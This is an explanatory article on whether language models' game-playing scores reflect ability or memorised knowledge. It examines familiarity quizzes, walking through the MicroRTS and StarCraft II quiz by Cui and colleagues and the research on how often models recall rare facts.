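# Testing whether a language model already knows a game: factual quizzes, unfamiliar environments and what the scores can show

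## Why a game score alone cannot tell ability from memory

Researchers often test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play video games. A game has a clear goal and a score that needs no human judge, and a long one takes planning, exploration and recovery from mistakes. But a model may have read how to win. In *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game for the Game Boy, thirsty guards block the gates of the town of Saffron City. To get past them, the player buys a drink from a vending machine on the roof of the department store in another town, Celadon City, and brings it to them. Human players have to discover this fairly arbitrary connection by exploring, but GPT-5, an OpenAI model, does not. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 could already describe the errand when asked how to finish the game.

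To see how such knowledge affects play, the same team built an agent, a program that lets a model choose an action, see the result and choose again, and ran it with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the first frame of *Pokémon Red*, the agent planned to trigger a scene with a character called Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 rounds it had got its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city. In *Pokémon Brown*, a fan-made game with the same look and controls but a new map and story, the agent wandered in and out of houses in the starting town and never got a Pokémon. Part of that gap may come from differences between the games, since in *Brown* the player has to walk to a neighbouring town to meet the professor. But the agent made its plan to meet Professor Oak in *Red* before it had explored anything, so skill at exploring cannot explain that plan.

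Newer and stronger results also leave it unclear how much is ability and how much is memory. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, from screenshots alone. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with a more generous harness, the software that describes the game state to a model, offers it actions and stores its notes. A blogger who writes as qingze repeated the experiment and read the model's running log. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze reports that Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item in the story, 141 turns before the item appeared in the game. qingze had concluded in an earlier post, *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, that the result is real but the capability behind it is probably not the one most people picture. qingze attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised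 walkthroughs, but that share is a guess. The early note shows that the model used memory, but not how much of its play depended on it.

### Exposure, recall and contamination

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers have it predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The finished model can't consult those documents, so whatever it retains of a Pokémon guide is stored in its weights, mixed with everything else it learned.

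When people say that a model "knows" a game, they can mean exposure or recall, often without distinguishing them. Exposure means that text, code or play records about the game were in the model's training data. Recall means producing a fact from the weights when asked. Exposure does not guarantee recall, much as a person can read a novel and later fail to name the hero's sister. Anyone can test recall by asking questions, but exposure is harder to establish because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data of the leading models.

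Contamination is exposure that lets a model score on a test by memory instead of by the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) give the example of two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. They count prior access as contamination only when it lets the test-taker reach the score without using the capability that the tester claims to measure. Having read a Pokémon guide therefore spoils a test of whether a model can find its way through an unknown world, but not a test of whether it has wide knowledge of video games, since reading guides is how it gained that knowledge.

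Memory of a game can also lower a score. The thirsty guards appear again in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes an independent developer's project to have the model Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*, the twin version of *Red*. In that game, the guard accepts any of three drinks from the vending machine. In the later remakes he wants a special item, Tea, which does not exist in the original. The model mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for Tea or trying to hand it over. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has never read about a game. For a second run, the developer told the model to act as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew of the plot and item locations, partly to get what the report calls "a cleaner test" of reasoning. Several of the mix-ups disappeared, but the instruction may also have kept the model from using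 helpful common knowledge in a few critical places. An instruction also doesn't remove anything from the model's weights. Angulo and colleagues reject a similar safeguard, telling a model not to seek out the answers during a test, because they argue that a guarantee can't depend on the tested system's obedience.

### What "capability" means when the game is the test

Evaluators commonly define capability in terms of reliable success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion), so one failure does not prove that the system lacks the competence.

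That definition is too broad for game experiments. A model that had memorised a complete walkthrough of *Pokémon Red* would reliably finish the game, and so would have the capability to finish it. Researchers want to test something narrower, which is whether a model can act well where no stored answer exists. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats capabilities as hidden factors that cause the differences in test performance and that an evaluator has to infer from a variety of results. Remembering a route and being good at finding routes are two such factors. They produce the same score on a famous game but different scores on a game that nobody has written about, which is why researchers look for such games.

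A model shows capability in the narrower sense when it solves a problem whose answer it has not memorized, even if it uses remembered facts to do so. The *Gemini 2.5* report contains an unusually clear example. On one road in *Pokémon Blue*, a slope keeps pushing the player south, and two tiles are open only to the north. A human escapes by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness put a delay between presses, so the model was stuck in a trap that the ordinary game does not contain and no guide could describe. After four hours of trying other things, it used Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited and that players do not normally use as an escape. The model had surely read what Fly does, since that is in every guide, but nobody had written down that Fly is the way off that tile.

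Such accidents are too rare to build an experiment on. A researcher who wants a whole game for which the model has no stored answers has to choose one and give some reason to believe that it was not in the model's training data.

### The familiarity probe and the argument behind it

A familiarity probe is a set of factual questions about a game, put to a model without letting it play, to estimate whether its training included text about that game. A full probe covers both a niche game, which has little written about it and may or may not be unfamiliar to the model, and a well-documented comparison game. Researchers ask the same kind of questions about the comparison game to show that the model can answer them about a familiar game. The questions should require only knowledge, not reasoning.

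Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) used all three in *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*. Their niche game was MicroRTS, a small strategy game used in AI research and competitions, and their comparison game was the commercial hit StarCraft II. They concluded from the gap between the scores that most of the models they tested had little internal knowledge of MicroRTS, though they claim only that accuracy indicates such knowledge "to a certain degree". Ashok and colleagues did the same with official and fan-made Pokémon games, and found that frontier models scored near perfect on the official games and below 30% on the fan-made ones.

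Researchers also use the questions to check games they have already chosen. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of browser adventure games, includes questions about specific situations in one representative game from each subgenre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of exposure, while GPT-4o showed "contamination and hallucination" in 3 of 10 questions. The sample is small, and the count combines remembered answers, which suggest that the model knew the game, with invented ones, which suggest that it didn't. One of GPT-4o's answers showed real knowledge of a game, but the model failed to carry out the corresponding action when it played. This failure to act on a fact that the model can state correctly is the knowing-doing gap.

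Written out in full, the inference from quiz to capability takes four premises. Each has a weak point.

1. *Only a model that has met text about the game can answer the questions.* This fails if the guess rate is high, that is, if a model with no exposure would still get a good share of the questions right by chance, common sense or knowledge of similar games.
2. *A model that has met such text would answer them.* This fails if recall fails, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that the strongest had stored over 95% of the Wikipedia facts tested but had trouble retrieving them, above all the rare ones.
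3. *So a score near zero on the niche game, beside a high score on a famous game, shows that the niche game is new to the model.* This fails if the two sets of questions differ in something besides exposure, such as how hard or how obscure the facts are.
4. *A model to which the game is new cannot be playing from memory, so its play shows capability.* This fails if the model plays well on habits remembered from similar games, or on advice and ready-made skills that the harness supplies.

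A researcher who reads a near-zero quiz score as a sign that the game is new relies on premise 2. If exposure would have produced right answers, then wrong answers mean no exposure. Premise 1 supports the opposite reading, in which a high score is a sign that the model has been exposed to the game, and so it also supports using a famous game as a yardstick. Premise 4 is about play, not the quiz, and it could be false even if the researcher had read every document in the training data and found no mention of the game.

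Some questions about models can only be answered with a game the model doesn't already know. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent gets better at a familiar task over repeated attempts, nobody can tell whether it learned a new rule from experience or recovered one from pretraining. The paper therefore uses new games with hidden rules. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Another option is an altered-rule world, a known game whose rules researchers have changed so that remembered facts become false. Both options require building or modifying a game, whereas a probe needs only a list of questions and can be used with an existing game.

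### Three things that "seen before" can mean

A model may have read about the game during training, in the rules, a wiki page listing the cost of each unit, or a forum thread about the guards of Saffron City. A familiarity probe is meant to detect this kind of exposure. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent it. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private set of genomics questions, which is compromised from the start if it was written from published case reports, because those reports are on the web and models train on them.

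A model may instead have seen solutions or records of play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) raises this possibility for tic-tac-toe and Nim, a simple counter-taking game, because the training data probably includes good and bad moves from many positions, though models still make mistakes in both games. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of the 1977 text adventure Zork, cannot rule out that the models had seen walkthroughs. It takes their low results, about 10% of the game completed on average, as a sign of little or no contamination, but the Tea episode and the knowing-doing gap both make that inference unreliable.

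The amount of similar material a model has seen also matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. Solving the next problem may take real reasoning from the first model and only pattern completion from the second, even though neither has seen that exact problem. Similarly, a model could have trained on thousands of recorded matches of a game, as bare lists of moves, without ever reading what a unit costs. It would fail a factual quiz but still have many remembered matches to draw on when it played.

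Finally, a model may have seen the test questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* treats this as the more severe case, since it can reduce a test to memorisation. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new public benchmarks spread quickly into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and developers then struggle to keep them out of the next model's training data. A familiarity probe can leak in the same way. Cui and colleagues printed all their MicroRTS questions, which is good practice because it lets others check the work, but a model trained later could learn those few answers from a copy of the quiz and know nothing else about the game.

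## The MicroRTS and StarCraft II quiz, step by step

Cui and colleagues wanted to test how well language models plan a long game against an opponent. StarCraft II is a natural setting for this, since players mine minerals, build bases and send armies at each other, and winning takes many decisions in the right order. Cui and colleagues chose MicroRTS, a much smaller game of the same kind, because they argue that models have already learned or memorised both facts about StarCraft II and experts' plans for it. They cite *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023), in which ten models played a text version of the game and Grandmaster-level experts judged how much four commercial models knew about it. Cui and colleagues used a quiz to check whether models also knew MicroRTS.

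### MicroRTS and Skill-RTS

The AI researcher Santiago Ontañón created MicroRTS in 2013 as a test bed for game-playing programs. RTS stands for real-time strategy, a genre in which both players act at once instead of taking turns. The battlefield is a grid, often eight squares by eight. Each player's workers collect a resource, which serves as money, and carry it to a base. The base produces more workers, and workers can build a barracks, which produces light, heavy and ranged soldiers. A player wins by destroying everything the other side has. If neither player does so before time runs out, the game is a draw.

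MicroRTS is small but not easy. Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues (2018) report in *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* that a player has about 35 options at a given moment in chess, about 180 in Go and more than 10^22 in MicroRTS on a 16-by-16 map. The MicroRTS number is so large because a player commands many units at the same time. A program also has to decide about ten times a second.

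Programs that play MicroRTS normally receive 27 numbers describing each square of the map and output 78 numbers for each square. On the eight-by-eight map that Cui and colleagues mainly used, this means 1,728 numbers in and 4,992 out, a format poorly suited to a language model. Their version, Skill-RTS, describes the board in words and gives the model five commands: move units, harvest, build, produce a unit and attack. Each command takes details such as a unit type or a location. Ordinary code turns the commands into game actions for the next 100 steps, and then the model plans again. The model's instructions include a manual of the rules, so even a model that failed the quiz had the rules when it played.

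### The ten questions

The team wrote five questions about each game. They took the facts from the MicroRTS project's wiki and from a StarCraft II wiki. In paraphrase, they asked:

| MicroRTS | StarCraft II |
|---|---|
| How long does a base take to build? | How many hit points does an SCV have? |
| How many hit points does a barracks have? | How many hit points does a Viper have? |
| How many resources does a light unit cost? | How many hit points does a Thor have? |
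| How long does a light unit take to build? | How many transport slots does a Medivac have? |
| How much damage does a ranged unit's attack do? | How many minerals does a Stalker cost? |

Hit points are the amount of damage a unit can take before it dies. The SCV, Viper, Thor, Medivac and Stalker are StarCraft II units. The SCV is a basic worker that every player of the Terran faction uses from the first seconds of a match. The two lists don't match question for question, since two MicroRTS questions are about build times and no StarCraft II questions are, while three StarCraft II questions are about hit points.

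Every answer is a single number. Cui and colleagues' appendix lists the questions without an answer key, but the part of the game manual they print elsewhere in the paper gives the time to build a base in MicroRTS as 250 time units. Other work on the game suggests the size of some of the other answers. *Generating Real-Time Strategy Game Units Using Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Sorochan and Guzdial, 2022) describes a program that invents new soldiers to fight alongside the three existing types. It starts with a random soldier that costs 1 to 3 resources, has 1 to 4 hit points and does 1 to 4 points of damage. If the existing soldiers are on the same scale, a model could easily get the light unit's cost or the ranged unit's damage right by luck, but it is much less likely to guess the 250 time units for a base.

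The damage question also has a single answer only under the game's default settings. *microPhantom* (2020), a paper about a program that plays MicroRTS, describes an optional mode in which the game draws each attack's damage at random from a fixed range. The question doesn't specify a mode, but a model that knew the wiki would probably give the default figure.

Cui and colleagues put the questions to 2024 versions of eight models. Six were closed commercial models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. The other two, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek V2.5, came from Chinese developers and had weights that anyone could download. All eight later played Skill-RTS against each other.

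### The scores and the misprinted average

The eight models averaged about 80% on the StarCraft II questions. On the MicroRTS questions, six of them got none right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all five right, and the other model got at least one right.

Cui and colleagues took Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect score as a sign that its training data included the source of the questions. They also concluded that most models know little about Skill-RTS, but the quiz asked about MicroRTS, the game on which they had built Skill-RTS. The units are the same in both, so a model that knew the MicroRTS wiki would know a good deal about Skill-RTS too. It would not know the five commands or the way the board is described.

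The paper gives the average MicroRTS score as "0.15%", which cannot be right because one of the eight models scored 100%. Even if the other seven had scored zero, the average would have been 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5%. This holds regardless of the number of questions or how the team marked them, as long as scores could not be negative.

The likeliest explanation is that someone worked out the average as a fraction, 0.15, and then added a percent sign. As a percentage, 0.15 is 15%. The second model's score, *s*, follows from that:

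(100 + *s*) ÷ 8 = 15, so *s* = 20.

A score of 20% is one right answer out of five. This gives the explanation some support, because the calculation could have produced a score that is impossible on a five-question quiz, such as 13%. Rounding doesn't change the result, because a true average between 14.5% and 15.5% would put the second model's score between 16% and 24%, and 20% is the only possible score in that range. Two right answers would have given an average of 17.5%.

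So the scores were probably 100% for one model, 20% for a second and zero for the other six. This is a reconstruction from the paper's wording, which doesn't name the second model or give its score. Readers can check it against the paper's chart of the models' accuracy.

The StarCraft II figure is also ambiguous. Cui and colleagues write that the average there is "up to 80%", which most naturally means an average of 80% but could also mean that the best model reached 80%. If the average was 80%, the models gave 32 right answers out of 40, compared with 6 out of 40 on MicroRTS.

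Correcting the misprint makes the average a hundred times larger but barely weakens the conclusion about most models. In the reconstruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave five of the six right answers on MicroRTS, and the other seven models together got 1 question right out of 35, or about 3%. If the overall average on StarCraft II was 80%, there were 32 right answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can account for no more than five of those, so the other seven models must have got at least 27 out of 35, or 77%. The gap between the games is therefore very large for seven of the models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows no such gap. Neither 0.15% nor 15% describes its result, so the individual scores are more informative than any average.

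### What the paper leaves unreported

Cui and colleagues print the questions but not the accompanying instructions, so it is unclear whether models could say they did not know or had to give a number. This matters because models will sometimes guess right when they have to answer, but will often score zero on partly learned facts when they are allowed to decline.

The paper also doesn't explain how the team counted refusals. "I have no reliable information about MicroRTS" and a confident "100 time units" both earn no marks for the question about the base, but the refusal suggests that the model recognised a gap in its knowledge. The wrong answer could come from a model that had never heard of the game, or from one that had read about it and mixed up two of its buildings.

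They also don't report how often they asked each question. They set the temperature to 0 in their experiments unless they state otherwise. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next word. If the quiz used this setting, repeating a question in the same words would have added little. But a model that only slightly favoured a wrong number would have given that number every time and scored the same as a model with no idea of the answer. Rewording the question could have helped to distinguish the two.

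Finally, Cui and colleagues don't confirm that they marked answers by exact match, the obvious rule for numbers, and both games leave some room for dispute about what counts as correct. Researchers use different terms for time in MicroRTS. Cui and colleagues count "time units", *microPhantom* uses "game ticks", Ontañón and colleagues write of "game cycles", and Sorochan and Guzdial write of "in-game seconds". A model that had learned a build time under one of these names might not connect it with a question that uses another. Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, has kept adjusting that game's balance for more than ten years, so a model could give a number that used to be correct.

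The public code does not supply these missing details. The description of the files in Cui's *Plan with Language, Act with Parameter* lists scripts for matches between models, between scripted programs, and between a model and a scripted program, but none for the quiz. Anyone repeating the quiz can use the same ten questions but has to invent the rest of the procedure.

### How public MicroRTS was before 2024

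MicroRTS was obscure but always public. Ontañón published the paper that introduced it in 2013, and an annual competition for MicroRTS programs began at an academic conference in 2017. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) printed the web addresses of the game's code and of new software for connecting the game to standard machine-learning tools. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) released a fuller version of that software, Gym-μRTS, and used it to train a program that, on a single map, beat every earlier competition entry they tested. By November 2023, researchers were already explaining the game to language models. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) includes a prompt that describes the units and what each can do.

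So MicroRTS has a public record, though a small one. The first competition had only three entries. In August 2025, a month before Cui and colleagues' paper appeared, the game's maintainers retired it, citing a lack of wide community use in a notice on the Farama Foundation's *MicroRTS* page. The record is also split among several names, including MicroRTS, μRTS, Gym-μRTS and MicroRTS-Py, the current name of the software that Huang and colleagues released.

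MicroRTS has since attracted more interest from people who work with language models. The MicroRTS LLM Competition's *Leaderboard*, set up for a conference in 2026, ranks language models by their results against six reference programs. A newer model's training data may therefore include far more about the game than GPT-4o's did, so anyone who wants to use MicroRTS as an unfamiliar game today would have to run the quiz again.

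The wiki had the numbers that the quiz asks for, but published accounts of the game often describe the units without them. The 2023 prompt, for instance, explains that light, heavy and ranged soldiers differ in durability, damage and attack range, but gives no figures. Ontañón and colleagues likewise explain what each unit is for but leave out its cost, hit points and build time. A model that had memorized both texts could still have scored zero on the five questions.

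Such a model would know some useful things. In the main event of the 2017 competition, the second-best program was a fixed script called POLightRush. It has one worker gather resources, builds a barracks, then keeps producing light units and sending them to attack. It won 67.2% of its games by the organisers' measure, against 68.2% for the winner, a much more elaborate program that searched through possible moves. Four of the eight maps were known in advance and had conventional starting positions. The simple scripts did well on these but worse on the four maps the organisers had kept secret. The competition report describes POLightRush in a single sentence. A model that remembered that sentence would have a good plan for an ordinary map, but none of the five questions would reveal this.

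## What a score near zero implies

Six of the eight models in the MicroRTS quiz got nothing right, which Cui and colleagues took as a sign that most models know little about the game. That interpretation depends on models usually recalling what they have read. Even if they do, having only five questions limits what a score of zero can show.

### How little five questions can rule out

Imagine a list of every factual question one could ask about a game. A model would get some share *p* of them right. If a researcher draws *n* questions from the list at random, the chance that the model misses all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the model's true accuracy is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

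*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model answers every question wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of facts it knows is 45% with five questions, 14% with 20 and 3% with 100. A model that scores zero out of five could therefore still know many of the facts. One that knew 40% of them would miss all five questions in about one quiz out of 13.

The formula also assumes that the questions were drawn at random, but Cui and colleagues picked theirs by hand. The six models' zeros don't amount to a sample of 30 either, because all six models got the same five questions. If those facts happen to be unusually hard to recall, all six would fail together.

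Some common ways of calculating error bars show no uncertainty when the score is zero. The textbook method adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed accuracy, but the standard error is zero when every answer is wrong, so the range runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on small tests. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width even at zero. Bootstrapping, which redraws many samples from the observed answers, has the same flaw as the textbook method, because if every observed answer is wrong, every redrawn answer is too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared such methods on right-or-wrong scores. With 15 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 69% of the time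 with bootstrapping and 96% of the time with the Wilson method.

### From wrong answers to the probability of exposure

An upper bound on accuracy is still not a statement about exposure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two. It needs the probability of exposure before the quiz, the guess rate *g*, and the share *r* of such questions that an exposed model would get right. If exposure and non-exposure are equally likely beforehand, then after *n* misses

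P(exposed) = (1 − *r*)^*n* ÷ [(1 − *r*)^*n* + (1 − *g*)^*n*]

Suppose a quiz has five questions, the guess rate is 5%, and an exposed model gets each question right 30% of the time. Suppose also that the tested model has a 50% chance of having been exposed. An exposed model will miss all five questions with probability 0.7^5, or 0.168, and an unexposed model with probability 0.95^5, or 0.774. Five misses therefore lower the probability of exposure from 50% to 0.168 ÷ (0.168 + 0.774), or about 18%. If an exposed model gets each question right 10% of the time, the same five misses lower it only to about 43%.

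The table shows the probability of exposure after different numbers of misses, with the same even starting odds and 5% guess rate.

| Share an exposed model gets right | 1 miss | 5 misses | 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 43% | 25% |
| 30% | 42% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 30% | 1% | below 0.1% |

More questions help a lot only if the misses are independent, and they may not be. A model that learned about the game under another name, such as μRTS, might fail every question that says "MicroRTS". In the extreme case, 30% of exposed models would recall everything and the other 70% would recall nothing. The average recall rate would still be 30%, but five misses would lower the probability of exposure only to 47%, and more questions of the same kind would not lower it further.

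The result therefore depends mostly on *r*, which the quiz on the niche game does not measure, so a researcher has to estimate *r* from other work.

### How often models recall rare facts they have read

Open models with public training data let researchers count exposures directly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched such data for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate the true exposure, because only a third of the documents in a sample the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

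To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once with the relevant documents removed for some of the questions. On well-covered facts, the model trained without those documents did much worse. On facts with few documents, the two versions scored about the same because both did badly. Few documents probably cover the numbers of a niche game, so a quiz on them can hardly distinguish a model that has read about the game from one that hasn't.

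*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how much the web discusses a subject. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and a version of GPT-3 19%. These scores include some correct guesses, because a model can often infer a person's nationality from the name.

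These models are now old, but later experiments with small models show the same pattern in a more controlled setting. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters only on English Wikipedia, with every mention of a person, place or thing in the text labelled. Their models correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training text, but only 7.4% of the whole question set, which Mallen and colleagues had built to include many obscure subjects.

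Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, also trained small models on Wikipedia and fitted a curve to the results. For a fact that occurs *x* times in the training text, the probability of a right answer is

1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + *x*)^α

where α measures how efficiently a model learns. For their most efficient model, α was 0.12. That gives 12% for a fact with no counted occurrences, which is in effect the guess rate, 34% after ten occurrences and 49% after a hundred. The test was also easier than a typical familiarity probe, because the models only had to rank a set of possible answers and did not have to produce one.

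Model size also affects how quickly recall rises with exposure. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall follows an S-shaped curve as models get larger and topics become more common. Near the bottom of that curve, exposure can increase severalfold with little effect on the score. A model could therefore score zero on two niche games even if there were ten times as much text about one as the other.

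### Facts that a model stores but cannot produce

A model can score low on recall even when it has stored the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained models on the biographies, taught them to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

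The researchers then looked inside the models to find out why. A model trained on only one biography per person had linked each fact to the sentences before it rather than to the person's name. It could continue "born on 2 October, studied at MIT, worked at..." but could not give the employer from the name alone. Training on varied biographies made the model link each fact to the name.

Guides, patch notes and forum arguments repeat the cost of a StarCraft II unit in many different sentences, much like the varied biographies. The build time of a MicroRTS base may appear in one wiki table and a few copies of it, which is much closer to the single biography. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem for commercial models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding varied biographies of some people also improved recall for people who had only one, and that mixing questions and answers into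 the main training data raised accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies. Commercial models train on plenty of varied descriptions and question-and-answer text, including tables of unit statistics from other games.

The direction of a question can also affect the score. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on made-up facts such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When the training sentence had put the description first, as here, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training sentence had put the name first, it almost never did. GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance on real people, naming 79% of celebrities' parents but only 33% of the celebrities when given the parent. The MicroRTS questions use the easier direction, giving a unit and asking for its number, which is the order a wiki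 uses. Asking which building takes 250 time units would be a much harder test of the same knowledge.

Asking the same question many times does not solve the problem either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to pick out right answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The gap between internal and expressed knowledge ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Nobody has repeated the measurement on models of the size that researchers usually test on games.

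### Recall in current models

The best evidence on larger models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tests the storage and recall of each fact separately. The researchers tested storage by giving a model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the fact, and having it continue the text. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four right.

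By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. For the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts and could recall 63% of those it had stored, compared with 85% recall for the most-viewed fifth. Multiplying 94.5% by 63% gives an overall recall rate of about 60% for the rare facts, far above the rates in the older studies. If that rate applied to a niche game, five misses would lower the probability of exposure from 50% to about 1%, so a score of zero would be strong evidence that the model had never read about the game.

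The study's result probably doesn't apply here, at least not in full. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as a training source, and even its little-read pages are more prominent than a wiki for a research game with a few dozen serious users. Results also varied widely between models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. The study did not include any of the 2024 models in the MicroRTS quiz. For those models and a thinly documented game, a recall rate of 10% to 30% is easier to defend than 60%, but no experiment has measured it.

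Step-by-step reasoning improves recall, even though a question such as how many hit points a barracks has requires no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with reasoning on and off. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation before the answer. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated many times, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the rest comes from the model listing related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve. But answers were more often wrong when the model had invented some of those facts.

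*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models with built-in reasoning had stored but could not recall directly. It helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of them by 20 percentage points. It also narrowed GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of a model that already reasons helps much less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), it raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by just over one point on two sets of trivia questions.

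Reasoning also raises the guess rate, because a model can work out a plausible answer from similar games. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning let models correctly answer questions about 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. Reasoning still helps someone trying to show that a game is unfamiliar. Suppose it raises recall after exposure from 30% to 65% and the guess rate from 5% to 15%. Five misses would then lower the probability of exposure to about 1% with reasoning, compared with 18% without it.

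The MicroRTS quiz almost certainly tested only direct recall. None of the eight models had a built-in reasoning mode. Except where they state otherwise, Cui and colleagues also limited replies to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for written reasoning.

### Why exact numbers are a harsh test

A question that requires an exact number gives no credit for partial knowledge. A model may retain the fact that light soldiers in MicroRTS take few resources and little time to build but lose the figures, or its training data may have described the game without giving them. In either case, it scores the same as a model with no knowledge of the game.

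Researchers have good reason to ask for numbers, which are often hard to guess. But a low guess rate mainly makes right answers informative, while a wrong answer is informative when an exposed model would usually have got the question right. Each miss multiplies the odds of exposure by (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *g*), where *r* is the share of exposed models that would know the answer and *g* is the share of others that would guess it. For an obscure number with *r* at 10% and *g* at 5%, the factor is 0.95, and five misses lower the probability of exposure from 50% to 43%. For an easier question with *r* at 60% and *g* at 20%, the factor is 0.5, and five misses lower the probability from 50% to 3%.

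A quiz meant to show that a game is new to a model should therefore ask about what texts on the game mention most often. For MicroRTS, it could ask for the names of the three types of soldier, because papers that describe the game in words usually give them. Failing several questions of that kind would be much better evidence that the model is unfamiliar with the game than failing to give a build time.

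### Refusals and other effects of the prompt

Developers train chatbots to admit when they are unsure, so a model may decline to answer a question about an obscure game even if its best guess is right. If the researcher marks refusals as errors, the score falls towards zero for a reason that has little to do with exposure. A model that declines four questions out of five and gets the other one wrong scores zero after only one real attempt. With the earlier figures of 30% recall and a 5% guess rate, one miss lowers the probability of exposure to 42%, whereas five misses would lower it to 18%. The refusals would count as further evidence against exposure only if exposed models declined less often than unexposed ones, which the researcher would have to show separately.

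In their test of celebrities' parents, Berglund and colleagues considered that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and that this training might also have made it withhold answers to harmless questions. They therefore repeated the test on Llama models without such training, and the imbalance between the two directions remained. They also found that GPT-4's score seemed to depend on the wording of the prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, but these only compared a question close to the Wikipedia text with a natural rephrasing. The instruction to give a short answer and nothing else stayed the same. The study also counted refusals and unverifiable answers separately, and excluded them from the accuracy figures. These made up less than 5% of the responses.

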